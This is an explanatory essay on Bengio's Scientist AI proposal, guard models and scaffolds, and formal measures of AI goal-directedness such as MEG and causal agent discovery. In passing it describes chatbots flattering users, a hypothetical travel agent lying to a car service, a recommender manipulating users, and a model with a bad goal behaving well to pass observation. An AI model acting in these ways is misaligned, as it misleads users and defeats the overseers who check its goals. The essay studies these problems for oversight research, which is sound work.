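An arbitrary choice and a persistent state are not enough to make a system worth investigating, since a thermostat's dial provides both. Bengio and colleagues could answer that a thermostat lacks intelligence. Whether a goal requires memory is a harder question. A neural network that picks chess moves from the current board remembers nothing between moves, but it still plays to win from start to finish. Its fixed weights encode its preference for winning, and the board records its progress. The 2025 paper accepts that a hidden agent might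 work out its situation from clues in a question. It suggests leaving the AI out of the questions, or asking about an imaginary world in which the AI's answers have no effect.

Raymond D, a critic of the paper, doubted that this would be enough. A sufficiently powerful predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself, and systematic errors in its model of the world could have the same effect as persistent goals. For instance, if it always overrated one supplier, its plans would keep favoring that supplier, even though each forecast was its best estimate.

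Publishing a prediction can also make it true. If a widely used app forecasts a fuel shortage, drivers fill their tanks and the pumps run dry, but if it forecasts normal supplies, the pumps stay full. Either forecast would be correct once published, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the system gives, and the system would in effect be choosing what happens. Bengio and colleagues raise this problem, which is one reason for their questions about imaginary worlds.

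The most practical objection is that a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Suppose someone asks a predictor how likely they are to reach the airport by six by taxi, train or private car, and it answers 70%, 90% and 85%. A short program can then book the train, report what happened and ask again. Bengio accepted this point in a 2026 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, and now plans to build an agent in much this way. The system's own answers might even give a user the idea. *Tools want to become agents* argues that a planning AI is itself an especially useful resource for its owner, so the best plan may be to let the AI act. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* similarly argues that an honest answer to the question of how to cure cancer might include building an agent.

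The current version of the proposal puts the agency outside the predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes surrounding code, called a scaffold, that holds the goal and must meet written, audited criteria. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the scaffold proposes installing a software patch, the predictor forecasts the consequences, and another layer blocks the patch if the forecast risk exceeds a limit. If this works, people can oversee the agent mostly by reading what someone wrote, as they can with a route planner.

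That depends on the predictor being honest, and the 2026 paper offers a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous one:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the data equally well before training favors any of them, and *C* is the factor by which training could accidentally multiply that share. For illustration, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. The paper proves the inequality under stated assumptions, but argues only informally that *R* and *C* are small. It argues that *R* is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to arise by chance, and that *C* is small because training never rewards the consequences of an answer and so does not directly favor those errors. The guarantee does not cover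 deliberate misuse, ordinary mistakes or the safety of the scaffold.

Bengio and colleagues also want to use the predictor as a guard that checks actions proposed by other companies' agents. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that a guard weaker than the agent cannot reliably block every harmful request. If the guard is just as capable, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent. Bengio's plan to build an agent from the predictor is a reasonable answer. However, LawZero, the organization Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, would need billions of dollars to train a full-scale version and has raised about $35 million.

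### What happened after 2023

The first popular chatbots were close to Karnofsky's tools, since they produced text and people decided what to do with it. From 2023, developers connected language models to browsers, code and payment systems. Karnofsky was right that producing an answer can be separated from acting on it, because a developer can still run a model without these connections. But systems that only produce answers did not remain the default, and most of the people who built agents were selling ordinary products, not secretly seeking power. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, attributes this change to business sense and user demand. Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, says demand for agents was the main practical objection to Scientist AI until Bengio extended the design.

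Gwern's economic prediction has therefore held up well, although people still use maps and spreadsheets that wait for instructions. The evidence for the prediction about intelligence is more mixed. GPT-3, an early large language model, gained its abilities by predicting a fixed collection of text, without acting on anything, which counts against the idea that a capable system must first learn by acting. But Gwern reports taking the danger of agents inside tools more seriously after seeing how well GPT-3 could imitate agents, and developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning to training.

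Yudkowsky predicted that planners and agents would be more alike internally than externally. With language models, they can be internally identical, since the same weights can run both a chatbot and an agent. Taking away a model's tools limits what it can do but doesn't remove any tendencies it acquired in training. Drexler's account fits the way companies divide work among several agents with limited jobs, but the same general model often does every job, so its flaws can appear in all of them.

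Chatbots also suggest that a system which only advises may have reason to mislead. Developers train them partly on human approval, and the models often flatter their users. Bengio and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that this can harm vulnerable people by encouraging dangerous beliefs or plans. Flattery doesn't prove that a model has a goal, but it is a tendency to tell people what they will like, and a model can have that tendency without access to tools.

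Giving only advice is therefore not enough to exempt a system from oversight of its goals. It does limit the immediate damage, because a system that only lists tickets cannot spend the user's money, and some safety frameworks and laws take this into account. But an exemption would also have to require that users can and do check the advice, and that neither the system's objective nor its training rewarded influence over them. An ordinary route planner meets these conditions, and so does a chess engine that a player uses to analyze a finished game. A travel assistant that only lists tickets may not, if it runs on a model trained to win approval and can put an expensive ticket first with a persuasive reason. The planner used by the managers with the thousand-step plan would not qualify either, even if it does not mislead them, because they can't check the plan they are following.

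## Measuring goal-directedness from behavior

Whether a system acts or only gives advice does not show whether it is pursuing an objective or following a simple rule. Some researchers have tried to measure this difference from a system's behavior. They suppose that the system has a certain goal, predict what it would do, and check how well the prediction fits. The method grew out of Daniel Dennett's intentional stance.

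### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explained the idea from the point of view of someone playing against a chess computer. The player can try to predict its next move in three ways:

- From the physical stance, the player traces the electric currents through the machine. This would work in principle, but there are far too many to trace.
- From the design stance, the player follows the program's instructions and assumes that the machine will carry them out properly.
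- From the intentional stance, the player asks which move would be best for an opponent who can see the board and wants to win.

In 1971, Dennett thought the best chess programs were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, which left the intentional stance as the only practical one. It is also the riskiest of the three. Its predictions fail if the machine breaks down, as those from the design stance do, but they also fail if a weakness in the program causes it to miss the best move.

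Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described the intentional strategy. The observer decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe given its position in the world and what it ought to want. The observer then predicts that the system will do whatever best serves those desires according to those beliefs. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, an observer can predict that it will go for the cheese without knowing anything about its brain. Often the strategy only narrows the possibilities. In a typical chess position, for example, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering.

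We can attribute beliefs and desires to almost anything, but doing so doesn't always help us predict behavior. Dennett gives the example of a lectern, which behaves exactly as if it believed it was at the center of the civilized world and wanted to stay there. Everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put, so the supposed desire adds no predictive power. Attributing beliefs and desires does help predict the behavior of mammals, clams, and even lightning. To explain how to protect a water pump, an electrician once told Dennett that lightning wants the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one.

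The thermostat is the simplest case that Dennett takes seriously. An observer can credit it with about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it is specific to heat. Suppose an engineer adds a camera to spot shivering people, some facts about geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, it becomes harder to imagine the device doing any other job and more natural to describe it as having beliefs about this room. Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which it becomes a real believer. This suggests a scale, but an overseer can use it only if someone can measure where a system falls on it.

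### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behavior. A "device" is a rule that goes directly from inputs to outputs. An "agent" is a goal combined with a planner that works out which actions serve it. The observer doesn't know which rule or which goal to suppose, so the method uses a mixture of each kind, a weighted average over many possible devices and another over many possible agents. Each mixture gives a probability to the behavior that the observer recorded. If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, gives:

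P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agents) ÷ [P(behavior | agents) + P(behavior | devices)]

One test used a triangle in a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. The experimenters chose the triangle's path, then calculated whether it was better explained as the behavior of a device or an agent. A device could respond only to the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Those inputs have 24 combinations, each with four possible moves, so there are 4^24, or about 280 trillion, possible rules. An agent wanted one of the four balloons and took a shortest path to it except when it made a mistake, and the calculation averaged over all possible error rates.

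Behavior looks goal-directed when it varies in the way that a goal would require, as a simplified case shows. Suppose the triangle takes ten steps down a straight corridor toward the red balloon. The agent mixture assigns a 1 in 4 chance that red is the goal, and averaging over error rates gives a 1 in 11 chance that all ten moves are correct, so the path has a probability of 1 in 44. Under the device mixture, the first move has a probability of 1/4 and each repetition makes the next one more likely (2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7), so the ten steps have a probability of 1 in 286. The odds in favor of an agent are only about 6.5 to 1, because "keep going" explains a straight line nearly as well as a goal does. Now suppose the path winds, and the triangle meets five different combinations twice each and makes the same move both times. The probability under the agent mixture is still 1 in 44, but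 under the device mixture it falls to 1 in 100,000, which raises the odds in favor of an agent to about 2,300 to 1.

Orseau and colleagues report the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation:

| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
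| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Raising *e* to the difference between two scores gives the odds. For the straight path to the balloon, the difference is 6.85, so the odds are about 940 to 1 in favor of an agent. For the circling triangle, they are more than 200 million to 1 in favor of a device, because one short rule describes the circles, while a triangle that wanted a balloon would be making many mistakes. The triangle that wandered to the blue balloon is still classified as an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach that a device would rarely have got there. The method can therefore detect a goal that a system pursues badly.

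The last two rows show that the result depends heavily on which explanations the observer includes. The score of 30.30 comes from a mixture in which agents may switch goals. When each agent had to keep one goal throughout, the score was 92.14, and the device explanation did better. For the random path, the method gives a 92% probability of a device, but only because the device mixture did less badly than the agent mixture. Guessing evenly among the four moves would score 138.6, which is better than either.

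Outside a small grid, the comparison depends on how simply each explanation describes the system. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a desire to reach the ground, which would not explain why its path curves. The thermostat is on the "knife edge", as Orseau and colleagues put it, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Their example of a clear agent is the policy network of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The network plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but its goal of winning takes a few words to state. Evan Hubinger's definition of an optimizer would exclude this network because it requires an internal search.

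Orseau and colleagues suggest measuring a device's simplicity by the length of the program that describes it, halving the device's weight for every extra bit. But a program can include a planner, so an observer can redescribe any agent as a device by adding a fixed number of bits. If the weight also reflects how long the program takes to run, devices that plan receive much less weight. Then nearly everything may look like an agent, because the agent explanation isn't penalized for the time its planning takes. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and depends on what the observer knows and assumes.

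The route planner looks like an agent when compared with a table of the best routes between every pair of junctions, because the table would be enormous and "it minimizes driving time" is far shorter. But Dijkstra's method takes only a few lines of code, which predict the planner's output exactly. Orseau and colleagues leave out the design stance for simplicity, although anyone checking a route planner would use it. If the possible devices included those few lines, the planner would be a borderline case, much like the thermostat.

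### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) drop the device explanation and compare how well a supposed goal predicts behavior with how well chance does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is a score rather than a probability. They consider a decision more goal-directed toward an objective the better "it is optimizing this objective" predicts it.

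Their main example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse can see the cheese, and it moves toward it 80% of the time. The supposed objective is worth +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. To score the mouse, an observer has to know what a mouse with this objective would do. A perfect mouse would always get the cheese, but the measure should also recognize goals in systems that make mistakes. The observer therefore considers every level of success that a mouse could have and, for each level, takes the most random policy that achieves it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and choosing the policy with the most entropy avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its objective and its level of success. For a single decision, these policies all have the same form:

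probability of an action ∝ *e*^(β × expected value of the action)

β measures how reliably the system pursues the objective. At β = 0 it acts at random, and when β is large it almost always picks the best action. For this mouse, the best-fitting value is β = ln 2, or about 0.69. That gives moving toward the cheese a weight of 2 and moving away a weight of ½, so the probability of moving toward the cheese is 80%.

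MEG is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to what the system did, minus the same quantity for an even guess. When there are several decisions, the differences add up:

MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [ln(predicted probability of the action) − ln(1 ÷ number of options)]

For the mouse, the first part is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. An even guess gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. If the mouse always moves toward the cheese, the prediction gives that move a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the score is 0.69. A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its moves are just as predictable from the objective (β is then negative). MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither result is likely to be an accident, and note that the second mouse's score could be given a minus sign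 instead. The unsigned version has an advantage for oversight, since a system that reliably works against its intended objective would also score high.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the measure has three useful properties. The first is that the scale of the objective doesn't affect the score. Nobody can observe whether cheese is worth one point or two to a mouse, so the choice shouldn't matter. An older method uses the objective without adjusting β. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, doubling the points raises the average log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018, as if the mouse had become more determined. In MEG, doubling the points halves the best β, so the prediction stays the same.

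Second, the score has fixed limits. It is never below zero, and a system that acts completely at random scores zero. The highest possible score is the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision, which a system reaches when there is a single best policy and the system follows it. Larger problems therefore allow higher scores, because they give a system more chances to show that its success isn't luck.

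The third is that a system scores zero for any objective it cannot influence. If nothing the mouse does affects the weather, all its policies achieve the same expected amount of sunshine. The most random of these policies is to move left or right with equal probability, so the hypothesis that the mouse wants sunshine predicts its behavior no better than an even guess.

Often an observer can't name the objective in advance. MacDermott and colleagues mention someone who suspects a content recommender of trying to change its users' preferences but doesn't know in which direction. The observer then tries a family of objectives and keeps the highest score. If the objective depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are three possibilities to try: the mouse prefers to get the cheese, prefers to go without, or doesn't care.

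They also prove that if an agent's actions now affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the agent scores at least as high for some objective about tomorrow as for any objective about next week. An overseer would therefore not have to wait years to find evidence of a long-term goal, provided that the measurement covers enough of tomorrow's world.

### Walking along a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff between them. On 30% of moves, wind also pushes it up one square. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for stepping on a cliff square, and loses 1 for stepping on any other square.

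In the first experiment, the agent chose some of its moves at random. Its goal-directedness score for the official objective was 2.4 with 10% random moves, 0.20 with 50%, and close to zero with 90%. When a neural network searched for the objective that best fitted the agent's behavior, the scores were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.09. Both sets of scores fall as behavior becomes more random, as they should.

The official objective can give a capable agent that makes occasional mistakes a much lower score than its general behavior suggests. In the second experiment, a perfect agent with a goal of one square scored 37.8, about 16 times as much as the agent with 10% random moves. This is probably because the logarithm heavily penalizes a prediction when something nearly impossible happens. A single action with a predicted probability of one in a million lowers the score by 13.8 points.

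The second experiment made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to four, always with a perfect agent:

| Squares in the goal | Official objective | Best objective found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the official objective fell by about half because more policies do well when the goal is large, which makes success weaker evidence that an agent was aiming at it. The score for the best objective found stayed high because the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal described that behavior better. In the first row, the search found an objective that scored lower than the official one, so it cannot have tried every possibility. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search can miss the best objective and gives only a lower bound.

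### A route planner with a perfect score

An example that is not from the paper shows what a high score means for the test cases. Suppose a route planner guides a car through six junctions with three exits each. Only one exit at each junction is on the fastest route, and the planner always picks it. Guessing evenly among the exits would give each choice a probability of 1/3, but we could predict every choice with certainty by assuming that the planner minimizes driving time. The planner therefore scores ln 3 at each junction, for a total of 6 ln 3, or about 6.6, which is the highest score possible in this problem.

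Suppose that a language-model travel agent also makes six choices among three options. It picks the one that serves its user best 80% of the time and each of the others, which are equally bad, 10% of the time. It scores 0.46 for each choice and 2.8 in total, less than half the planner's score. Yet the agent, unlike the planner, might lie to a car service during a taxi strike. Its score is lower because a single objective predicts its choices less well, and an agent may need more investigation precisely because it fills the gaps in a request unpredictably.

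A thermostat can score higher than a planner. If it turns the heating on or off once a minute, and one setting is always better, it scores ln 2 each time, or about 998 in a day. Dividing by the highest possible score makes the numbers easier to compare, but it gives both the thermostat and the planner 100%.

The planner's score is Yudkowsky's optimization power in different units. Only one of the 3⁶ = 729 routes through the six junctions is best, which gives about 9.5 bits, or 6.6 with natural logarithms. MEG improves on optimization power by crediting imperfect systems and giving no credit for outcomes a system can't influence. But it has the same weakness as a guide to oversight, because a high score doesn't single out systems whose goals someone needs to investigate. The planner, for example, scores high by following an objective that anyone can read.

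MEG also leaves out part of Dennett's reason for adopting the intentional stance. The lectern failed Dennett's test because people could already predict its behavior without assuming it had desires. MEG requires only that assuming a goal predicts behavior better than chance, even if a short rule would predict it just as well. This excludes the lectern, which has no options to choose from, but includes the thermostat and the planner.

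### What the score depends on

Of the limits MacDermott and colleagues name, the choice of variables is the most basic. If the objective can refer to the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest score, because an observer can suppose that it wanted to do exactly what it did. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would not be very informative. Leaving out a relevant variable can have the opposite effect. If the travel agent favors hotels that pay a commission and nobody records the commissions, the score could be misleadingly low. The level of detail can also matter, such as whether the observer records a price or only whether it was under the limit. A low score therefore means that the chosen variables provide little evidence of a goal, and the system may still have one.

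The calculation can also take a lot of computing power. Finding the right predictions requires working out how well different policies would do in the same environment, so a record of past behavior is not enough. This is easy in a grid of 40 squares, but MacDermott and colleagues expect that it may be impractical for systems with many variables, and they describe their experiments as preliminary. No one has a simulator for a travel agent's whole environment, which includes booking sites, other people's calendars and how a colleague responds to an email.

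Third, the score applies only to the situations tested. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move leads them into different parts of the environment. An objective may also predict behavior well only because it happens to correlate with the real one. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the environment and observing the system afterward might distinguish the two objectives, as in a related causal definition of agents, but they leave this to future work.

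Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that an observer who knows an AI's objective still may not be able to predict from its past behavior what it will do in new conditions. In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments to help as many patients as possible. It has learned exactly how often each treatment works (40% of the time for the first and 60% for the second) and how both relate to blood pressure. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two different models of the disease fit everything the AI has learned. In one, the first treatment works for 20% of these new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%. The AI's past behavior is the same under both models, so an observer can't use it to tell which treatment the AI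 will prefer for the new patients.

A theorem by Bellot and colleagues gives the exact condition under which past behavior can rule out a decision in this kind of new situation. Loosely, the condition is easier to meet when similar circumstances were common before, so an observer who had seen many patients with that blood pressure could predict more. This limit on prediction matters more for oversight of goals than for oversight of outputs. The proof also assumes that the AI reliably does what it believes is best, and an observer could predict even less about a less consistent system.

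### A mouse without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue against the whole approach, often using variations on the mouse example. In one variation, the grid contains no cheese, so no policy is better than any other and moving at random counts as pursuing cheese as well as possible. They argue that the definition is too permissive because it makes any agent goal-directed toward anything outside its influence.

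The definition already resolves this objection, because a system that cannot influence an objective scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score available in an empty grid, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed there. That is true, but a score of zero means there is no evidence of goal-directedness, which seems the right result for all of them. The score does not rule out an interest in cheese. The mouse might run straight to the cheese in another grid, but only a measurement there would show it.

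In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard are unsure whether the rule about influence covers this case, since the mouse's moves do lead to different positions, though all have the same value. The rule as stated applies only when the system's decisions have no effect on what the objective measures. But its proof depends only on every policy having the same expected value, which is also true here, so the mouse again scores zero. An observer who decided that the path mattered as well as the ending could get a different score. This is another instance of the problem of choosing variables, which MacDermott and colleagues accept.

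Their objection about the grain of goals is much harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or only to secure it for later. Rajcic and Søgaard describe the general problem as telling a goal apart from the same goal with one more condition attached. MEG can separate two such goals if they predict different behavior in the situations measured. Otherwise, it gives them the same score. The travel agent's goal, for example, could be "get the user to the airport by six" or "get the user to the airport by six without lying to anyone". Both predict the same bookings until something like the taxi strike makes lying useful.

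Rajcic and Søgaard also put a second mouse in the grid. If the two compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. The causal diagram now contains a loop, which MEG does not allow. Methods from game theory can handle some loops, but the observer has to assume in advance whether the mice are partners or rivals, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A similar problem arises when a travel agent haggles with a hotel's pricing software. An observer could treat the pricing software as part of the environment while its decision rule stays the same, but not once the two keep adapting to each other.

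Looking inside the system might avoid these problems, and MacDermott and colleagues expect this approach to have advantages once researchers understand neural networks better. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) call for combining behavioral and internal evidence, partly because consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability and partly because a system with a bad goal could behave well when that serves its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that internal evidence will settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, then trained other programs to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance, which may be because many different sets of weights can do the same job. The result is weak evidence against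 more careful methods that examine what a network computes as it runs.

### How much depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. On their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They would still allow such scores, but want researchers to state the assumptions behind them and use them only where those assumptions hold. They would prefer to watch how agents behave together in realistic simulations, which does not require defining a goal first.

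Dennett had answered a similar charge in 1981, arguing that observers choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict every particle on Earth without attributing beliefs or desires to anyone. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move to place an order for 500 shares. But they would miss that countless other movements, or even another broker, could have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. That pattern is real even if the Martians never look for it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends formal measures of goal-directedness along similar lines, arguing that they make the observer's interpretation explicit and relative to a list of candidate objectives.

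*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) examines what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, and takes no position on whether a "true" agent has to meet further conditions. Instead of comparing predictions, *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) counts a system as an agent if its physical workings are consistent with those of a rational agent solving a POMDP, a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of its situation.

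A goal-directedness score depends on which variables, candidate objectives and situations the evaluator chooses. Once those are fixed, anyone can check the score. But two companies that chose differently could measure the same AI travel agent and report very different scores, each calculated correctly. A regulator that required an investigation above a certain score would therefore have to specify all three choices, and would still need a separate way to exempt simple devices such as thermostats.

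## Testing for adaptation, and the problem of where the system ends

A score such as MEG depends only on what a system does in the situations an evaluator has measured, so two systems that behave identically in them get the same score. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes two tic-tac-toe programs. One takes the rules and the current board as input and uses minimax, a method that follows every possible continuation to the end of the game and assumes that the opponent always makes the best reply. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. The table would need at most 3⁹ = 19,683 entries, because each of the nine squares holds an X, an O or nothing. If a programmer fills it with the minimax program's moves, the two programs play identically.

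If the rules change so that anyone who gets three in a row loses, the minimax program reads the new rules and goes on playing perfectly. When the second program has two in a row and the next square is free, its table still lists that square, so it takes the square and loses. Shah says the minimax program looks like it is "trying to win" because that goal predicts what it will do in new circumstances. An observer could say that the second program is trying to follow its table, but describing this goal takes as long as writing out the table.

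*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into a causal definition, proposing that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe works as well as a plumber's plug, but it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

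Kenton and colleagues argue that the older method of comparing agents with devices can mistake such accidents for agency, because it is based only on what a system actually does. That method is also of little use when a system makes a single two-way choice, since no description of the choice can be much shorter than the choice itself. A test for adaptation can still work in that case.

### A mouse on ice

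The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1.

If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese in two ways. It can move right and find the cheese there (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or slip left and find it there (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025), for a total of 0.7. Choosing left gives 0.3. A mouse that wants cheese should therefore go right, but so would a clockwork mouse that can only turn right. They differ only once the experimenter changes the cheese or the ice:

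| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

In the third row, the ice is so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way, so choosing left is the best way to reach the right-hand square. Unlike the clockwork mouse, a mouse that learns to do this is responding to the effects of its choices.

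The mouse needs a chance to notice the change. If the experimenter secretly moves the cheese for a single run, a perfectly rational mouse will still go to the right, so its failure to find the cheese is not evidence against agency. The experimenter therefore has to leave the cheese in its new place for many runs and look at the mouse's behavior after it has stopped learning.

### Finding decisions and objectives by experiment

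The mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese are ordinary variables, which can take new values on every run. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each, which specifies how that variable depends on the others. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is how likely the cheese is to be on the right. Causal models usually treat mechanisms as independent, because making the ice more slippery doesn't normally change where the cheese is likely to be. An agent is an exception because its policy responds to other mechanisms.

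The experimenter first changes one variable at a time, holding the others fixed, and records what responds. The policy responds to both the ice and the cheese. To find out what the mouse cares about for its own sake, the experimenter cuts the link between position and cheese, perhaps by flipping a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to the ice, so the mouse's position mattered only as a means. Nothing in the model depends on getting the cheese, so there is no similar link to cut, and the procedure marks the cheese as a possible objective.

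A last check tests whether the mouse's policy responds to the cheese because of what the mouse's choice does. The experimenter carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses, and the policy should then stop responding to where the cheese is. Suppose the cheese sits on a cooler, and moving the cooler to the left makes the floor icier. The ice now responds to where the cheese is, but it would do so even if the mouse's position no longer affected anything, so it fails the check and the procedure doesn't count it as making a decision. The procedure identifies the mouse's choice as the decision and the cheese as the objective, without the experimenter having to guess either in advance.

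Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions, some of them demanding. Every agent must always choose the best available policy and break ties in a consistent order, which real mice and language models don't do. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds decisions but may also report some that don't exist. It can also be slow. With 20 variables that each have two settings, checking every pair under every combination of the rest could take about 100 million comparisons, though faster methods exist for some cases.

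In the discussion under *discovering agents*, a post that presents the work, Roman Leventov objected that the method could not be used to find agents in real data. If nobody can intervene on a mechanism, Leventov wrote, it is "purely a product of the modeller's imagination". One of the paper's authors agreed that an algorithm for listing all the agents in an environment was not yet possible, but said the main value lay in knowing which experiment would, in principle, settle whether something is an agent. That is useful for clearing up arguments, but a regulator would need an experiment that someone can run.

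### The thermostat and its designers

Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat by imagining that its heater starts to cool the room. The thermostat turns the heater on because the room is cold, the room gets colder, and the heater stays on. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have wired the thermostat the other way round. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so the combined system counts as an agent.

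They reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in an environment where actions had different effects. The resulting policy generally is not an agent, because it is fixed once training ends. Orseau and colleagues treated AlphaGo's policy network as the clear example of an agent, but it fails this test. If the rules of Go changed so that the smaller territory won, the trained network would keep choosing its old moves.

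Kenton and colleagues take this to show that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. One of them, replying to comments, extended the idea to spinal reflexes, which would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. The same author suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that are agentic in themselves instead of inheriting agency from their design, training or evolution. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably would not quite qualify.

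But it would be a mistake to exempt every system that isn't a proper agent. A driverless car with a frozen policy could have learned in training to brake too late for cyclists, and it would do so on every trip whether or not it could adapt. The verdict on agency is more useful for deciding what to examine. The car's developer can retrain it under altered conditions and see what changes, which may reveal more about the objective it acquired than watching the finished car.

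### A corrected map and a changed tool

The route planner is harder to classify. Once someone adds the roadworks to the four-junction map, the planner switches to the route through C. If its policy is "from A, drive through B", the correction has changed the policy. If its policy is Dijkstra's method, which turns any map into a route, only the input has changed. The minimax program is hard to classify for the same reason, because it also ran unchanged code on new rules.

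A route planner with live traffic data doesn't have to wait for a person to correct the map. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues call GPS navigation "somewhat goal-directed" in *Agency from a causal perspective*. But even this planner adapts to only some of the changes that matter. If a driver always turned left when the planner recommended right, a system that used any available means to get the driver to the destination would learn to recommend right when the driver needed to go left. An ordinary planner keeps displaying the fastest route from wherever the car ends up, because its calculation covers the roads but not how drivers respond to the display.

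Kenton and colleagues found a less reassuring case in a proposed content recommender. Its designers had worried that a recommender might push people toward extreme views because their clicks are then easier to predict. They proposed scoring each recommendation by the clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, instead of by actual clicks, and concluded that such a system had no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But developers commonly build user models from past clicks, which partly reflect how earlier recommendations influenced people. If people became easier to sway, the click data would change, which would change the model's predictions and then the recommendations. The system would be adapting to its own influence on users, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence. A recommender whose user model came from another source might not adapt this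 way, even though the original diagram would look the same for both systems.

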